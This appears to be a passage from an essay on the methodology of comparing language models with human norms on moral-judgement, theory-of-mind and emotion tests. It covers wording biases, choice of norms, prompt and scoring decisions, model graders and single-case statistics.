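Vignettes allow a more direct comparison. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses 62 stories from four earlier papers on moral dilemmas. Psychologists had designed such stories to test which details change people's judgements, such as whether the protagonist harms one person as a means of saving others or only as a side effect, whether he uses personal force, and whether the victim would have died anyway.

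For each story, 25 people said whether the protagonist's action was permissible. Nie and colleagues classed a story as "yes" if more than 60% of the 25 people called the action permissible, "no" if fewer than 40% did, and "ambiguous" otherwise. They sorted the models' answers into the same three classes.

GPT-4 had the highest agreement with people, at 42%. But people were divided on 29 of the 62 stories, so a program that always answered "ambiguous" would have agreed with them 47% of the time. GPT-4 did better than that program on a second measure, which is how often a model gives a higher "yes" probability to a story that most people accept than to one that most people reject. GPT-4 got 74% of these pairs right, compared with 50% for guessing or always answering "ambiguous".

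The measures also diverge for two GPT-3.5 models, the later of which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. The share of story pairs ordered correctly fell only slightly, from 67% to 61%. But the average distance between the model's probability of saying yes and the proportion of people who said yes rose from 0.30 to 0.51 on a scale of 0 to 1, and a measure that penalises confident disagreement rose more than threefold. The later model's answers were apparently much more extreme than the earlier one's.

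Models also don't always answer. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, four models chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. GPT-4 made a clear choice in about 95% of scenarios, but Llama 2 in only 80%. Refusals may cluster around certain subjects, such as the doctor's overdose in the Defining Issues Test. If researchers drop those items, they compare the model with people on a narrower range of moral questions than the original test covered.

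### Why a high correlation is not agreement

In 2023 Danica Dillion and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and people's average ratings. This sounds like near-perfect agreement, but a correlation measures something narrower. If h is the average human rating of an act, m is the model's rating, and h̄ and m̄ are their averages over all the acts, then:

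r = Σ(h − h̄)(m − m̄) / √(Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²)

The formula subtracts the average from each set of ratings and divides by the spread, so the result doesn't depend on how harsh the model's ratings are overall or how widely they vary between acts. In this invented example, people and two models rate how wrong five acts are on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Act | People (average) | Model A | Model B |
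|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping a queue | 3 | 1 | 8.0 |
| Faking an illness to miss a wedding | 4 | 2 | 8.2 |
| Reading a housemate's diary | 5 | 5 | 8.3 |
| Keeping cash found in a taxi | 6 | 8 | 8.4 |
| Letting a colleague take the blame | 7 | 9 | 8.6 |
| Correlation with people | | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Average distance from people | | 1.6 | 3.3 |

People's ratings of the mildest and worst acts differ by 4 points. Model A's differ by 8, and Model B's hardly differ at all. Model B also rates jumping a queue more harshly than people rate letting a colleague take the blame. Yet both models' ratings correlate almost perfectly with people's, and Model B's correlation is slightly higher even though its ratings are further from people's on average.

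Averages also hide disagreement between people. Suppose half of the sample gives reading the diary a rating of 2 and the other half gives it an 8. The average is 5, with a standard deviation of 3. A model that answers 5 in every run matches the average exactly, but it would be a poor substitute for the sample, in which no one answered 5.

*Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (2023) repeated eight psychological experiments with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. GPT-4's answers were closest to people's overall. But even when models' answers correlated highly with people's, the models tended to exaggerate the effects found in people, partly because their answers varied less. A psychologist who used these models in place of participants would often find the right effect but overestimate its size.

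### Swapping yes and no

On a test with only yes-or-no questions, a model can also match or miss the norm because of the wording. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2024) examined this and other biases in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, which appeared in a journal in 2025 under a slightly different title. They began with 22 dilemmas and a representative American sample of 285 people. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, according to a report on the psychology news site PsyPost (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*).

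Nine dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, as when a household decides whether to save water in a drought. The models chose the altruistic option more often than people did, which departs from the human norm but is hardly a failing. The other 13 set the greater good against a moral rule. In these, the models had a stronger omission bias than people. They usually favoured doing nothing, even when that broke the rule.

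In a second study, with 474 people, the researchers reworded the dilemmas so that "yes" and "no" changed places. For example, a tester might ask whether Ines should report her brother's tax fraud, and in a separate conversation whether she should keep quiet about it. Someone who says yes to the first question should say no to the second. Most models leaned towards "no" whichever way the question was put, so their advice could reverse with the wording. People didn't show this bias. The models showed the same biases in a third study, which involved 491 people and used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

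To find the cause of the biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one trained for chatbot use, one without that training, and Centaur, which was trained on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version had strong biases. This suggests that chatbot training produces them, though the comparison covers only one family of models.

A "no" bias can make a model look more or less human than it is. If 30% of people would report the brother, a model that always says no agrees with the majority when the question is about reporting him and disagrees when it is about keeping quiet. Testers who ask both questions can separate the model's leaning from the effect of the wording, as Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, does with two simple formulas:

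leaning = p₁ + p₂ − 1

bias = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that the model supports an action when supporting it means answering yes, and p₂ is the probability when supporting it means answering no. Suppose a model answers yes to "Do you approve?" 30% of the time and no to "Do you oppose?" 80% of the time. Its leaning is 0.1, slightly in favour, and its bias is −0.5. If the tester had asked only the first question, the model would have appeared to oppose the action.

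Huang tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on 20 dilemmas, using more than 1.3 million requests. He varied which answer came first and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest apparent bias, −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. Of this, −0.70 came from avoiding the word "yes" and −0.21 from favouring the answer printed last.

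GPT-5.6-Luna, a newer model, seemed almost unbiased (−0.08) when it ran without reasoning. But with neutral labels, it had a pull of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. A tester who only swapped yes and no would have missed this. Reasoning removed most of Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias, but in other models some pulls remained or changed form.

The biases were largest on dilemmas where a model was almost evenly split between the options. Where it strongly favoured one option, it gave the same verdict in both wordings. A test made up of easy moral questions could therefore miss a model's sensitivity to wording.

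Some earlier comparisons of models with people may need re-examining. On two classic dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that a reasoning model said yes more often than GPT-4o. The reasoning model may give more weight to the number of lives saved, but Huang's results show that reasoning can also change how readily a model says yes. The number of yes answers can't distinguish between these explanations.

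The labels on the options can have a similar effect. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' choices changed when "Case 1" and "Case 2", the labels used in the self-driving car study, were replaced with "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements "cannot be upheld". That is a strong conclusion, but choices that change with the labels are poor evidence of a moral preference.

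### Whose norm?

Even with careful wording, the result depends on which people supply the norm. Abdulhai and colleagues found a distance of 0.9 between PaLM and conservative South Korean students, but 4.4 between PaLM and liberal American students. Norms can also differ among people with the same political label. DaVinci2 was at a distance of 1.2 from conservative internet users and 2.6 from conservative American students. A claim that a model's values are "human-like" or "conservative" therefore needs to specify the human sample used for comparison.

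A model may also answer differently in Arabic than in English, which complicates the comparison. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) gave four models a newer version of the moral foundations questionnaire in eight languages, 100 times per language. The repetitions help researchers distinguish differences between languages from random variation, but they can't tell from the scores alone whether those differences come from the values in the training text or from the translation. They also need a norm from Arabic speakers to judge whether the models' Arabic answers resemble theirs.

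Simmons found that a model adapts its moral justifications to the political identity that the prompt suggests, and called this "moral mimicry". If a model argues differently with liberals than with conservatives, its score on prompts without political cues describes only one of the ways it answers.

A norm from one country may be reasonable for a clinic there, since clinicians want to know whether a patient differs from other people in that country. But a chatbot has users all over the world, so one country's norm may not suit it. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) name moral pluralism as one of the main difficulties in testing such systems. Averaging across all countries wouldn't solve it, because an average can hide disagreement, just as a rating of 5 didn't represent the people who were divided over the diary.

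### Every test carries a theory

*Theory Trace Card* (Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues, 2026) argues that every moral test contains a theory of what morality is, whether or not its designers state it. These theories are disputed. Kohlberg's critics, for example, say his stages favour individualistic cultures, are biased by gender and neglect intuition and emotion. If they are right, a high P score may partly reflect a preference for one culture's way of arguing.

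*Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022) mentions objections to moral foundations theory's claim that the foundations are innate and to its choice of factors, which two critics called "contrived". A rival theory, dyadic morality, explains moral judgement in terms of harm. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues point out that tests based only on harm leave out judgements about honour and sanctity, which are central to morality in many non-Western societies. A model could do well on such a test and still misjudge what people in those societies find wrong.

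One proposal is for researchers to publish a short card with each test. The card names the theory and its components, states which of them the test covers, describes the task and scoring, and lists what the scores can't support. In the example given, a model picks the fair action and gets credit for agreeing with people. The card states that the test covers only one of the five foundations in moral foundations theory. It also states that "fairness" combines equality with proportionality, so the score can't distinguish a model that would divide a bonus equally from one that would divide it by hours worked. The theory's newer questionnaire measures equality and proportionality separately.

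A card can't show which theory is correct, and two researchers might fill it in differently for the same test. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues consider such differences useful because they reveal the disagreement. The Italian battery would benefit from a card because its scoring assumes Turiel's distinction.

Agreement with people also doesn't show why a model gave its answer. Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of morally relevant considerations. Testing competence requires varying the details of a question and seeing whether the answers change. Judgements should change when the victim would have died anyway, if people think that matters, and stay the same when the order of "yes" and "no" is swapped. Nie and colleagues tested morally relevant details and found that they affected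 models' judgements quite differently from people's, even though newer models agree with people more often overall.

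## Writing the prompts and scoring the answers

Swapping "yes" and "no" can reverse a model's moral advice, and other procedural details can change scores on belief and emotion tests just as much. A tester has to settle these details before the first run, because afterwards they may be tempted to keep whichever version gave the most interesting result.

### Instructions and conversations

The simplest choice is to give the model the same instructions as the people in the norm sample, as Loconte and colleagues did, but instructions written for people leave a lot unsaid. A person asked to explain a character's remark knows that the examiner wants one short reason, while a chatbot may offer five. Holl-Etten and colleagues therefore asked for the single most likely answer. De Haan and colleagues told their models to answer accurately but briefly.

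Adapted instructions can also make the task easier. In the hinting study by Brunet-Gouet and colleagues, GPT-3.5 scored 40–45% at first, but 60–80% when the testers added cues or asked directly about the character's intentions. Instructions about the answer's format are easier to defend than cues like these, unless the norm sample got the same cues.

Testers may also try several wordings and keep the best. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) reports no significant difference between most of the prompt templates it compares. Where the difference was large, the template the researchers had chosen usually did better than the alternatives. People get only one wording, so a tester who selects a prompt this way should do so on practice items and use different items for the test.

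A test can run in one conversation or use a new one for each story. Strachan and colleagues ran the whole test in one conversation, much as a person takes a test in one sitting, but GPT-3.5 made more irony errors early in the conversation than later. Starting a new conversation for each story avoids this problem while keeping the questions about that story together.

A single follow-up question can change a model's answer. De Haan and colleagues told Claude, with its reasoning turned off, that Jake had put toys in a shoe box and written the label himself. Claude answered that Jake would believe the box contained Nike shoes. The researchers asked why because they wanted an explanation, but Claude responded as if they had corrected it, saying they were right to question this and changing its answer to toys.

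People and models may also differ in their access to the story. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 people on questions about beliefs nested up to five levels deep, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is. They couldn't reread the stories while answering and got 39% right. A model has the full text in its input when it answers, so a fair comparison would let people reread it too.

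### Free answers or multiple choice

You et al. asked four models the same 900 questions in two forms, first as open-ended questions and then with seven options: the right answer, five wrong ones and "I don't know". The table shows the percentage of right answers.

| Model | Free answer | Seven options |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34.0 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.4 | 58.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.2 | 44.0 |
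| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36.2 | 30.0 |

Claude Opus 5.5 came last when the models wrote their own answers and first by a wide margin when they chose from options. The researchers suggest that options provide cues and let a model eliminate wrong answers. They found signs that two smaller models, whose internal workings they could examine, were eliminating answers, but this doesn't explain why Claude gained 58 points while DeepSeek lost six.

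*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that answer options could also lower scores. Without the options in HiToM, another test of nested beliefs, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 55% to 69%. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 48% to 63% with reasoning turned on but fell from 56% to 51% with it off. Because removing the options raised some scores and lowered others, no fixed correction can make scores from the two formats comparable. A human norm also applies only to the format in which people took the test.

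Free answers work well when the story contains the answer, as in most false belief tests. They are harder to score when a question, such as why one girl smiles at another, has many sensible answers. Gong and colleagues had models reason before seeing the answer options. This helped on HiToM, but not on two tests with more open questions, where a model could reach a reasonable answer that wasn't among the options.

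The order of the options matters in multiple-choice questions. The two smaller models in You and colleagues' study favoured option A, although the right answer appeared equally often in each position. *SoMi-ToM* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to put the options in three random orders, collect five answers for each order, and take the majority answer. But a majority of 15 answers is usually more accurate than a single answer, so it isn't equivalent to one person's choice.

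Another method, from *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), is to read the probability that the model gives each option immediately after the word "Answer:". This avoids rambling and unfinished replies, and shows how close the second choice was. But it prevents the model from reasoning before it answers, and it requires access to the model's probabilities.

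### Reasoning, examples and temperature

Asking a model to think step by step mostly helps models that don't already do so by default. On the English belief questions in *XToM* (2025), this instruction raised GPT-4o's score from 54% to 73% but lowered the score of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, from 76% to 67%. In *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, the instruction made no significant difference for GPT-4 or R1.

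Some reasoning models have a setting for how much effort they spend. Gong and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 scored 84% on HiToM at the lowest setting and 69% at the highest, though the setting hardly mattered on two other tests. They conclude that long deliberation harms social reasoning, but their limit on reply length may be a simpler explanation. They limited replies to 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it, and R1's errors were concentrated in replies of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, about the length of 2,048 tokens of English. If replies that were cut off counted as wrong, the limit alone could produce this pattern. It could also explain why scores rose when the researchers interrupted a model's reasoning and made it answer.

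De Haan and colleagues, by contrast, found that Claude did better on altered stories with reasoning than without, and about equally well either way on the strange stories. Testers should therefore report the effort setting and the length limit, and count unfinished replies separately. Allowing reasoning seems fair in a comparison with people, who can also think before they answer.

Solved examples in the prompt seem to matter less. In *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, adding three examples barely changed the scores of most Qwen models, and only the smallest model improved noticeably, by 6%. People in the norm sample usually saw no solved examples, which is a good reason to leave them out.

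In the same study, changing the temperature either made no real difference to GPT-4's score or lowered it. A temperature of 0 makes a result easier to repeat, while the default setting is closer to what users get. De Haan and colleagues point out that testers can't set the temperature on many reasoning models. For those models, the only option is to run the test several times at the default.

### How many runs

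Klein and Kovacs (2024), in *The performance of ChatGPT and Bing on a computerized adaptive test*, gave ChatGPT (running on GPT-3.5) and Bing's chatbot (based on GPT-4) a vocabulary test three times each. For each item, the chatbots had to pick the two words in a list that were closest in meaning. They sometimes chose a word that wasn't in the list, such as "big" to go with "large".

Thirty-three items came up more than once for the same chatbot. It answered 14 of them (42%) correctly in one session and incorrectly in another. Yet its total score barely changed, and all six totals were between the 92nd and 96th percentiles of a sample of 9,093 people.

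The 42% partly reflects the design of the test. An adaptive test selects items close to the test-taker's level, where a person of that ability has about an even chance of being right. If a model has probability p of getting an item right each time, the chance that one of two independent answers is right and the other wrong is:

2p(1 − p)

This is 50% when p = 0.5 but 9.5% when p = 0.95. A model's answers should therefore contradict each other much less often on an easy false belief test.

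The result is still a reason not to read too much into single items. A model that fails a story in one run may pass it in the next, whereas a person who misses a word usually doesn't know it and will probably miss it again.

The number of runs needed depends on how much the total score varies between runs. If the standard deviation across runs is s, the standard error of the average over n runs is s/√n. In Holl-Etten and colleagues' study, the standard deviation of the total on the Story Comprehension Test was 2.64 points out of 14 for GPT-3.5 in German and 0.74 for GPT-4 in English. To get the standard error down to half a point, a tester would need 28 runs in the first case and three in the second.

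### English and German

Testing in the language of the norms avoids translation problems, but a tester may want to know whether the result holds in another language. Holl-Etten and colleagues gave three tests in both English and German, ten times each. On the Story Comprehension Test, the test-taker reads seven stories and explains why a character in each said or did something. In one, Monica tells her daughter, who is sometimes late, that she'll get no dinner unless she is home by five. A complete explanation earns two points and a partial explanation earns one.

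The researchers also counted answers with uncertainty markers such as "maybe". The table gives percentages.

| Measure | GPT-3.5, English | GPT-3.5, German | GPT-4, English | GPT-4, German | Typical adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faux pas score | 84 | 80 | 92 | 92 | 95 |
| Social stories score | 20 | 28 | 63 | 67 | 60 (men), 70 (women) |
| Story comprehension score | 56 | 56 | 64 | 88 | 64 |
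| Uncertain answers, faux pas | 30 | 35 | 36 | 42 | – |
| Uncertain answers, story comprehension | 14 | 50 | 30 | 27 | 6 |

The faux pas test has between 16.1 and 22.5 uncertain answers per run, out of 54. Story comprehension has between 1.0 and 3.5, out of 7.

GPT-4 scored 24 points higher on story comprehension in German than in English, which is surprising because its training text was mostly English. It may have understood the English stories but explained them less completely. On four of the seven stories in English, it earned 10 or 11 of 20 possible points over the ten runs. Its total varied too little between runs for these scores to be a mixture of full marks and zeros, so it probably got one of the two points nearly every time.

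The prompts also differed. In German, the model was told to read the story carefully, and in English only to read it. In the published English version, Monica's daughter is Laura in one sentence and Lara in another. Such details may not matter, but a tester who wants to compare languages should first make the prompts match.

The prompt may also have contributed to the uncertainty markers, because it asked for the "single most likely answer" and a model could begin its reply with "most likely". The researchers could test this by removing those words from the prompt and counting the markers again.

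### Refusals and unclear answers

A model may refuse, say that the story doesn't contain enough information, or give an answer that fits no category. Suppose it answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 10 incorrectly, and says "I don't know" to the other 30. Its score is 60% if the tester counts the uncertain answers as wrong, but 86% if the tester leaves them out.

Researchers have used both rules. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* sorts false belief answers into right, wrong, no answer and something else, and calculates accuracy from only the first two. Strachan and colleagues counted "unclear" as wrong on the faux pas test before they reworded the question. When Llama 2 just repeated a question, they had it answer again.

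Generating a new answer makes sense after a technical fault, such as an empty reply. It is harder to justify after a refusal, because it gives the model extra attempts that people don't get. A good rule is to report right, wrong, uncertain and refused answers separately, and to calculate the score with and without the last two. "Cannot be determined" should also be the right answer to at least a few items. Otherwise the test penalises caution without measuring whether the model is cautious on the right items.

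### Rubrics and scorers

A rubric is a set of rules for turning free answers into points. Tests like the strange stories usually ask whether a character's statement was true and why the character said it, but studies combine the two answers in different ways. Attanasio and colleagues gave one point per story, and only if both answers were right. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2023) gave one point for the first answer and up to two for the explanation. De Haan and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 2, based mainly on the reasoning, and gave one point when a model corrected itself, as Claude did about Jake's shoe box.

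A model that answers the first question correctly but gives a completely wrong reason scores 33% under the second rubric and 0% under the other two. The tester should therefore use the rubric that was used for the human norm, even if another one seems more sensible.

Two scorers should mark at least some of the answers independently. The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of answers to which they give the same mark, but scorers who guessed would also agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

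κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, two scorers agreed on 95% of answers, with a kappa of 0.88, which implies that chance agreement was about 58%. If both had marked 95% of the answers as right, chance agreement would have been 90.5%, and the same 95% agreement would have given a kappa of only 0.47. On tests with ceiling effects, scorers can therefore agree on nearly everything and still disagree about most of the wrong answers.

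Published agreement between scorers is mostly high. Holl-Etten and colleagues report kappas of 0.91 to 0.97. In Strachan and colleagues' study, agreement was lowest on the strange stories, at just over 88%. These figures compare scorers within one team, who may share habits that another team doesn't. The two Italian teams could therefore each have high agreement while one gives ChatGPT 54 points on the emotion stories and the other gives it 31.

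### Models as graders

Open-ended answers take a long time to mark, so some researchers use a model as a grader. In *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024), GPT-4 and Llama 3 marked answers to strange stories from 0 to 2, using the correct answers as a reference. The two models agreed on more than 80% of the answers they marked. Their agreement doesn't show that they marked the way people would, because two models can make the same mistakes.

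In *Large language models for autism*, Poglitsch, Reiss and colleagues (2025) compared how GPT-4o and four psychologists marked 21 people's answers to questions about faux pas, irony, hints and lies. Using GPT-4o cost 24 cents in total, and its scores didn't differ significantly from the psychologists'. But the statistical test compared the two sets of scores as a whole. If the psychologists gave Ana 40 points and Ben 30, and GPT-4o gave Ana 30 and Ben 40, the test would show no difference. To show that GPT-4o can replace a psychologist, the researchers would need to compare the marks answer by answer.

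Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, made this kind of comparison for a different task. They had GPT-4o sort about 3,800 written explanations by the features each one mentioned, while two researchers sorted 379 of them by hand. Agreement, measured with Gwet's AC1, was 0.83 on whether an explanation mentioned a feature and 0.97 on what it said about that feature. AC1 is more reliable than kappa when some categories are rare. The researchers had revised GPT-4o's instructions until it agreed with them on these 379 explanations, so a new batch would have been a stricter test.

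### Can scorers be blind to the source?

Scorers may be more generous or more severe when they know an answer came from a chatbot. Hiding the source therefore seems sensible, though Zhao and colleagues' main results suggest it may not be enough.

Researchers gave eight strange stories to GPT-5 in 15 sessions and to 53 people. All 120 of GPT-5's answers earned the full two points, compared with 267 of the 424 human answers (63%). Some of the other 157 human answers may have been incomplete rather than wrong, since an incomplete explanation earns one point. The researchers then paired each GPT-5 answer with a human answer to the same story that had also earned two points. They showed each of 1,920 people one pair and asked half of them which answer came from the AI and the other half which came from the human.

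Zhao and colleagues measured success with d′, which is 0 for guessing and rises as people tell the sources apart more reliably. The score was 0.77 for people looking for the AI answer, or roughly two right choices out of three, and 0.27 for those looking for the human one, only slightly better than guessing. In an earlier experiment with GPT-4's answers, the scores were 1.36 and 1.10.

The answers contained much more information about their source than people used. A simple statistical classifier using 12 features of the text identified the human answer in 92.5% of the GPT-5 pairs and 98.3% of the GPT-4 pairs. The main clue to GPT-4's answers was their length. GPT-5's answers were about as long as people's but had more punctuation and fewer typing errors.

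A scorer usually sees one answer at a time, which makes the source harder to guess than when two answers are shown side by side. But someone who marks hundreds of answers can notice that some never contain typing errors. People who often used chatbots were also better at spotting GPT-5's answers. Model graders may recognize the source even more easily, since GPT-5 reached a d′ of about 2 when it judged the pairs.

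Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether recognising the source changes the marks. A tester could find out by having one group of scorers mark the answers with spelling and punctuation corrected, and a second group mark the originals. Scorers could also guess the source of each answer after marking it. If they mark human answers they mistake for a model's differently from equally good ones they recognise as human, hiding the source has not made the scoring impartial.

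## Placing a model's score among human scores

In a study in L'Aquila, ChatGPT-3.5 got 31 of the 58 emotion stories right, which Attanasio and colleagues reported was significantly worse than typical people (p = 0.01). But by another standard calculation from the same data, about one in eight typical people would do as badly, and clinicians don't call such a result impaired. Before calling a model's score normal, impaired or superhuman, a researcher has to choose a norm and a statistical test and decide what counts as one test-taker, and each of these choices can change the conclusion.

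### Cut-offs that healthy people miss

The Italian battery's cut-off for theory of mind is 12 out of 13, and according to Loconte and colleagues, only 5% of healthy people score lower. But the typical young adults in L'Aquila averaged 11.52 (SD 1.26), which is below the cut-off. The cut-off for happiness is 10, the maximum score, but a second group of typical young adults averaged 8.13 (SD 1.69).

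An average and a standard deviation don't show individual scores, but they limit how many people can have had full marks. If people fall d points short of the maximum on average and the standard deviation is s, the proportion who missed at least one item can't be lower than:

d² / (d² + s²)

For happiness, d is 1.87 and s is 1.69, so at least 55% of a healthy group scored below a cut-off that about 5% should fall below. For theory of mind, by a similar calculation, at least 7 of the 54 people scored below 12, and about half of the 54 did if the scores were roughly normally distributed.

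These figures would discredit the cut-offs if everyone had marked the tests the same way, but the marking may have differed. In L'Aquila, people earned a point for a theory of mind story only by answering both questions correctly. *Exploring the social cognition network in young adults with autism spectrum disorder* describes a scheme in which each question earns between 0 and 1, yet the maximum for the 13 stories is still 13. Half a point per question would produce that maximum. ChatGPT-3.5 failed two stories in L'Aquila but answered one of the two questions correctly in each. Half points would raise its score from 11 to 12, which is enough to pass.

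The averages in L'Aquila would rise too, though the published figures don't show by how much. Loconte and colleagues followed the 2003 criteria, which their article doesn't spell out. The lists of accepted emotion words may differ too. The L'Aquila averages therefore don't prove that the cut-offs were wrong for the people and scorers of 2003, but they do show that nobody should use those cut-offs to judge a score from L'Aquila. The 54 people whose answers the same team marked by the same rules are a better norm for ChatGPT, though the sample is small.

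A researcher who looks up a norm by the test's name may also find one for a different version. Mazza, Le Donne and colleagues (2023), in *Normative values and diagnostic optimisation of three social cognition measures*, revised the theory of mind, emotion and social situation tests and published new norms from 580 healthy people aged 14 to 50. The Italian emotion test in *Theory of mind in mild cognitive impairment and Parkinson's disease* has only 35 stories, so a score of 31 is close to the maximum on that version but only just over half the maximum on the one ChatGPT took.

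Even with the right norm, a low score may not mean much. Mazza and colleagues compared healthy people with 38 autistic people and 35 people with schizophrenia spectrum disorders. They reported the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen healthy person scores higher than a randomly chosen patient, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. The revised emotion test reached 0.67 for autism and exactly 0.50 for schizophrenia, and the theory of mind test reached 0.70 and 0.65. If a low emotion score is such weak evidence about a person, calling a model "impaired" because of its score adds little information.

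A battery with many cut-offs also produces failures by chance. The Italian battery has 17. If 5% of healthy people fail each one and the scores are unrelated, the chance that a healthy person fails at least one is:

1 − 0.95¹⁷ ≈ 0.58

The scores are probably correlated, which lowers the figure, but a single failure is still unremarkable. GPT-3.5's four failures are harder to explain by chance.

### One model against 54 people

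A z-score treats the average and standard deviation of the norm sample as if they were exactly right for the whole population. *A taste for words and sounds*, a case study of someone who experiences tastes in response to words, explains why this is a problem. With fewer than about 50 people in the sample, z-scores make a single case look more abnormal than it is. The psychologists John Crawford and David Howell devised a test that allows for this:

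t = (x − M) / (S × √((n + 1) / n))

Here x is the individual's score, M and S are the mean and standard deviation of the sample, and n is the number of people in it. The researcher looks up t in the t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which resembles the normal distribution but has thicker tails, especially when n is small. According to *Improving the Ability to Write Persuasive Texts in a Boy with Autism*, the method suits even control groups of fewer than ten people.

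A patient who scores 1.8 standard deviations below the average is near the 4th percentile on the normal curve, which counts as impaired. But if the norm comes from only ten people, like Blair and Cipolotti's controls, t is −1.72 with 9 degrees of freedom. That puts the patient at about the 6th percentile, just inside the normal range.

Attanasio and colleagues didn't use this test, but they published all the numbers it needs. The calculation for ChatGPT-3.5's emotion score, which is not in their paper, is:

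t = (31 − 40.15) / (7.57 × √(55 / 54)) = −9.15 / 7.64 ≈ −1.20

With 53 degrees of freedom, this corresponds to about the 12th percentile. A score would have to be 27 or lower to fall in the bottom 5%. With a sample of 54 people, any percentile from roughly the 6th to the 20th is plausible. *Recovery from Adolescent Anorexia Nervosa and Associations with Diurnal Patterns* describes an effect size that researchers can report alongside t. This effect size estimates the average difference, in standard deviations, between the individual and a randomly chosen member of the comparison population. For ChatGPT-3.5 it is −1.21.

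The published p-value of 0.01 comes from a binomial test, which answers a different question. Typical people got 40.15 of the 58 stories right on average, or 69.2%. Attanasio and colleagues calculated how often someone with exactly a 69.2% chance on every story would end up as far from the average as ChatGPT-3.5 did. The standard deviation of that imaginary person's total is:

√(58 × 0.692 × 0.308) ≈ 3.5

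A score of 31 is 2.6 of these standard deviations below the average, which is why the p-value is small. But the imaginary person's score varies only by luck, while real people also differ in how good they are at the test, or at least in how well their vocabulary matches the list of accepted words. Their scores had a standard deviation of 7.57, more than twice as large. If those scores follow the normal curve, about a third of typical people would score significantly above or below their own group's average by the binomial test.

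The binomial test can show whether a model's accuracy is below the human average by more than chance would explain. ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy is probably that far below. But about half of all people also score below average, so this result doesn't show whether the model's score is unusual.

Another of the paper's significant results weakens under the single-case test. ChatGPT-4's perfect score of 13 on theory of mind was significantly better than the autistic group's average of 9.45 (p = 0.02), but the single-case test gives t = 1.20, which suggests that about one autistic person in eight would do as well. This estimate is rougher than the one for emotions because the test assumes that scores follow a normal curve, and 13 is the highest possible score.

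### Sixty runs are not sixty people

In their t-tests, Schlegel and colleagues counted 60 runs, ten from each of six models, as if they were 60 people. The degrees of freedom show this, because in such a test they equal the combined size of the two groups minus 2. For the STEU, the paper gives 258 degrees of freedom and a sample of 200 people, so the other group must have had 60 members. The same calculation gives 60 for all five tests.

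The table shows these numbers. Its last column adds a single-case calculation that treats the average of the six models as one test-taker. The percentiles are not in the paper and are based on the assumption that human scores are normally distributed.

| Test | People | Degrees of freedom | People's average (standard deviation) | Models' average | Models' percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | 112 | 170 | 52 (7) | 78 | Above 99th |
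| STEU | 200 | 258 | 60 (13) | 78 | 92nd |
| GEMOK-Blends | 180 | 238 | 67 (18) | 85 | 84th |
| GECo regulation | 149 | 207 | 56 (11) | 86 | Above 99th |
| GECo management | 149 | 207 | 45 (18) | 75 | 95th |

Schlegel and colleagues report p < 0.001 for every test, but the percentiles are more informative. About one person in six scores at least as high as the average model on GEMOK-Blends, while hardly anyone does on the STEM or the regulation test.

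Counting runs as people makes the statistics depend on how long the researchers keep going. With r runs and n people, the formula is:

t = (models' average − people's average) / (Sₚ × √(1/r + 1/n))

Sₚ, the pooled standard deviation, combines the variation among runs with the variation among people. Each additional run makes 1/r smaller, so t grows. It also gives more weight to the variation among runs. On the STEU this was only 5 points, compared with 13 among people, so adding runs lowers Sₚ. That increases even the effect size, Cohen's d, which is the difference between the averages divided by Sₚ. The next table shows how the STEU results would change with the number of runs if the averages and standard deviations stayed the same. Only the middle row comes from the study.

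| Runs | t | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (one per model) | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| 60 (ten per model) | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| 600 (a hundred per model) | 28.2 | 2.3 |

In all three rows, the same six models score 18 points higher than the same 200 people. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, uses the term pseudoreplication for the mistake of treating dependent observations as independent. The effect sizes from Strachan and colleagues' five story tests have a similar weakness, because they come from ranking 15 runs of one model together with about 50 people.

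A standard formula estimates how many independent observations a set of repeated ones is worth:

effective number = N / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

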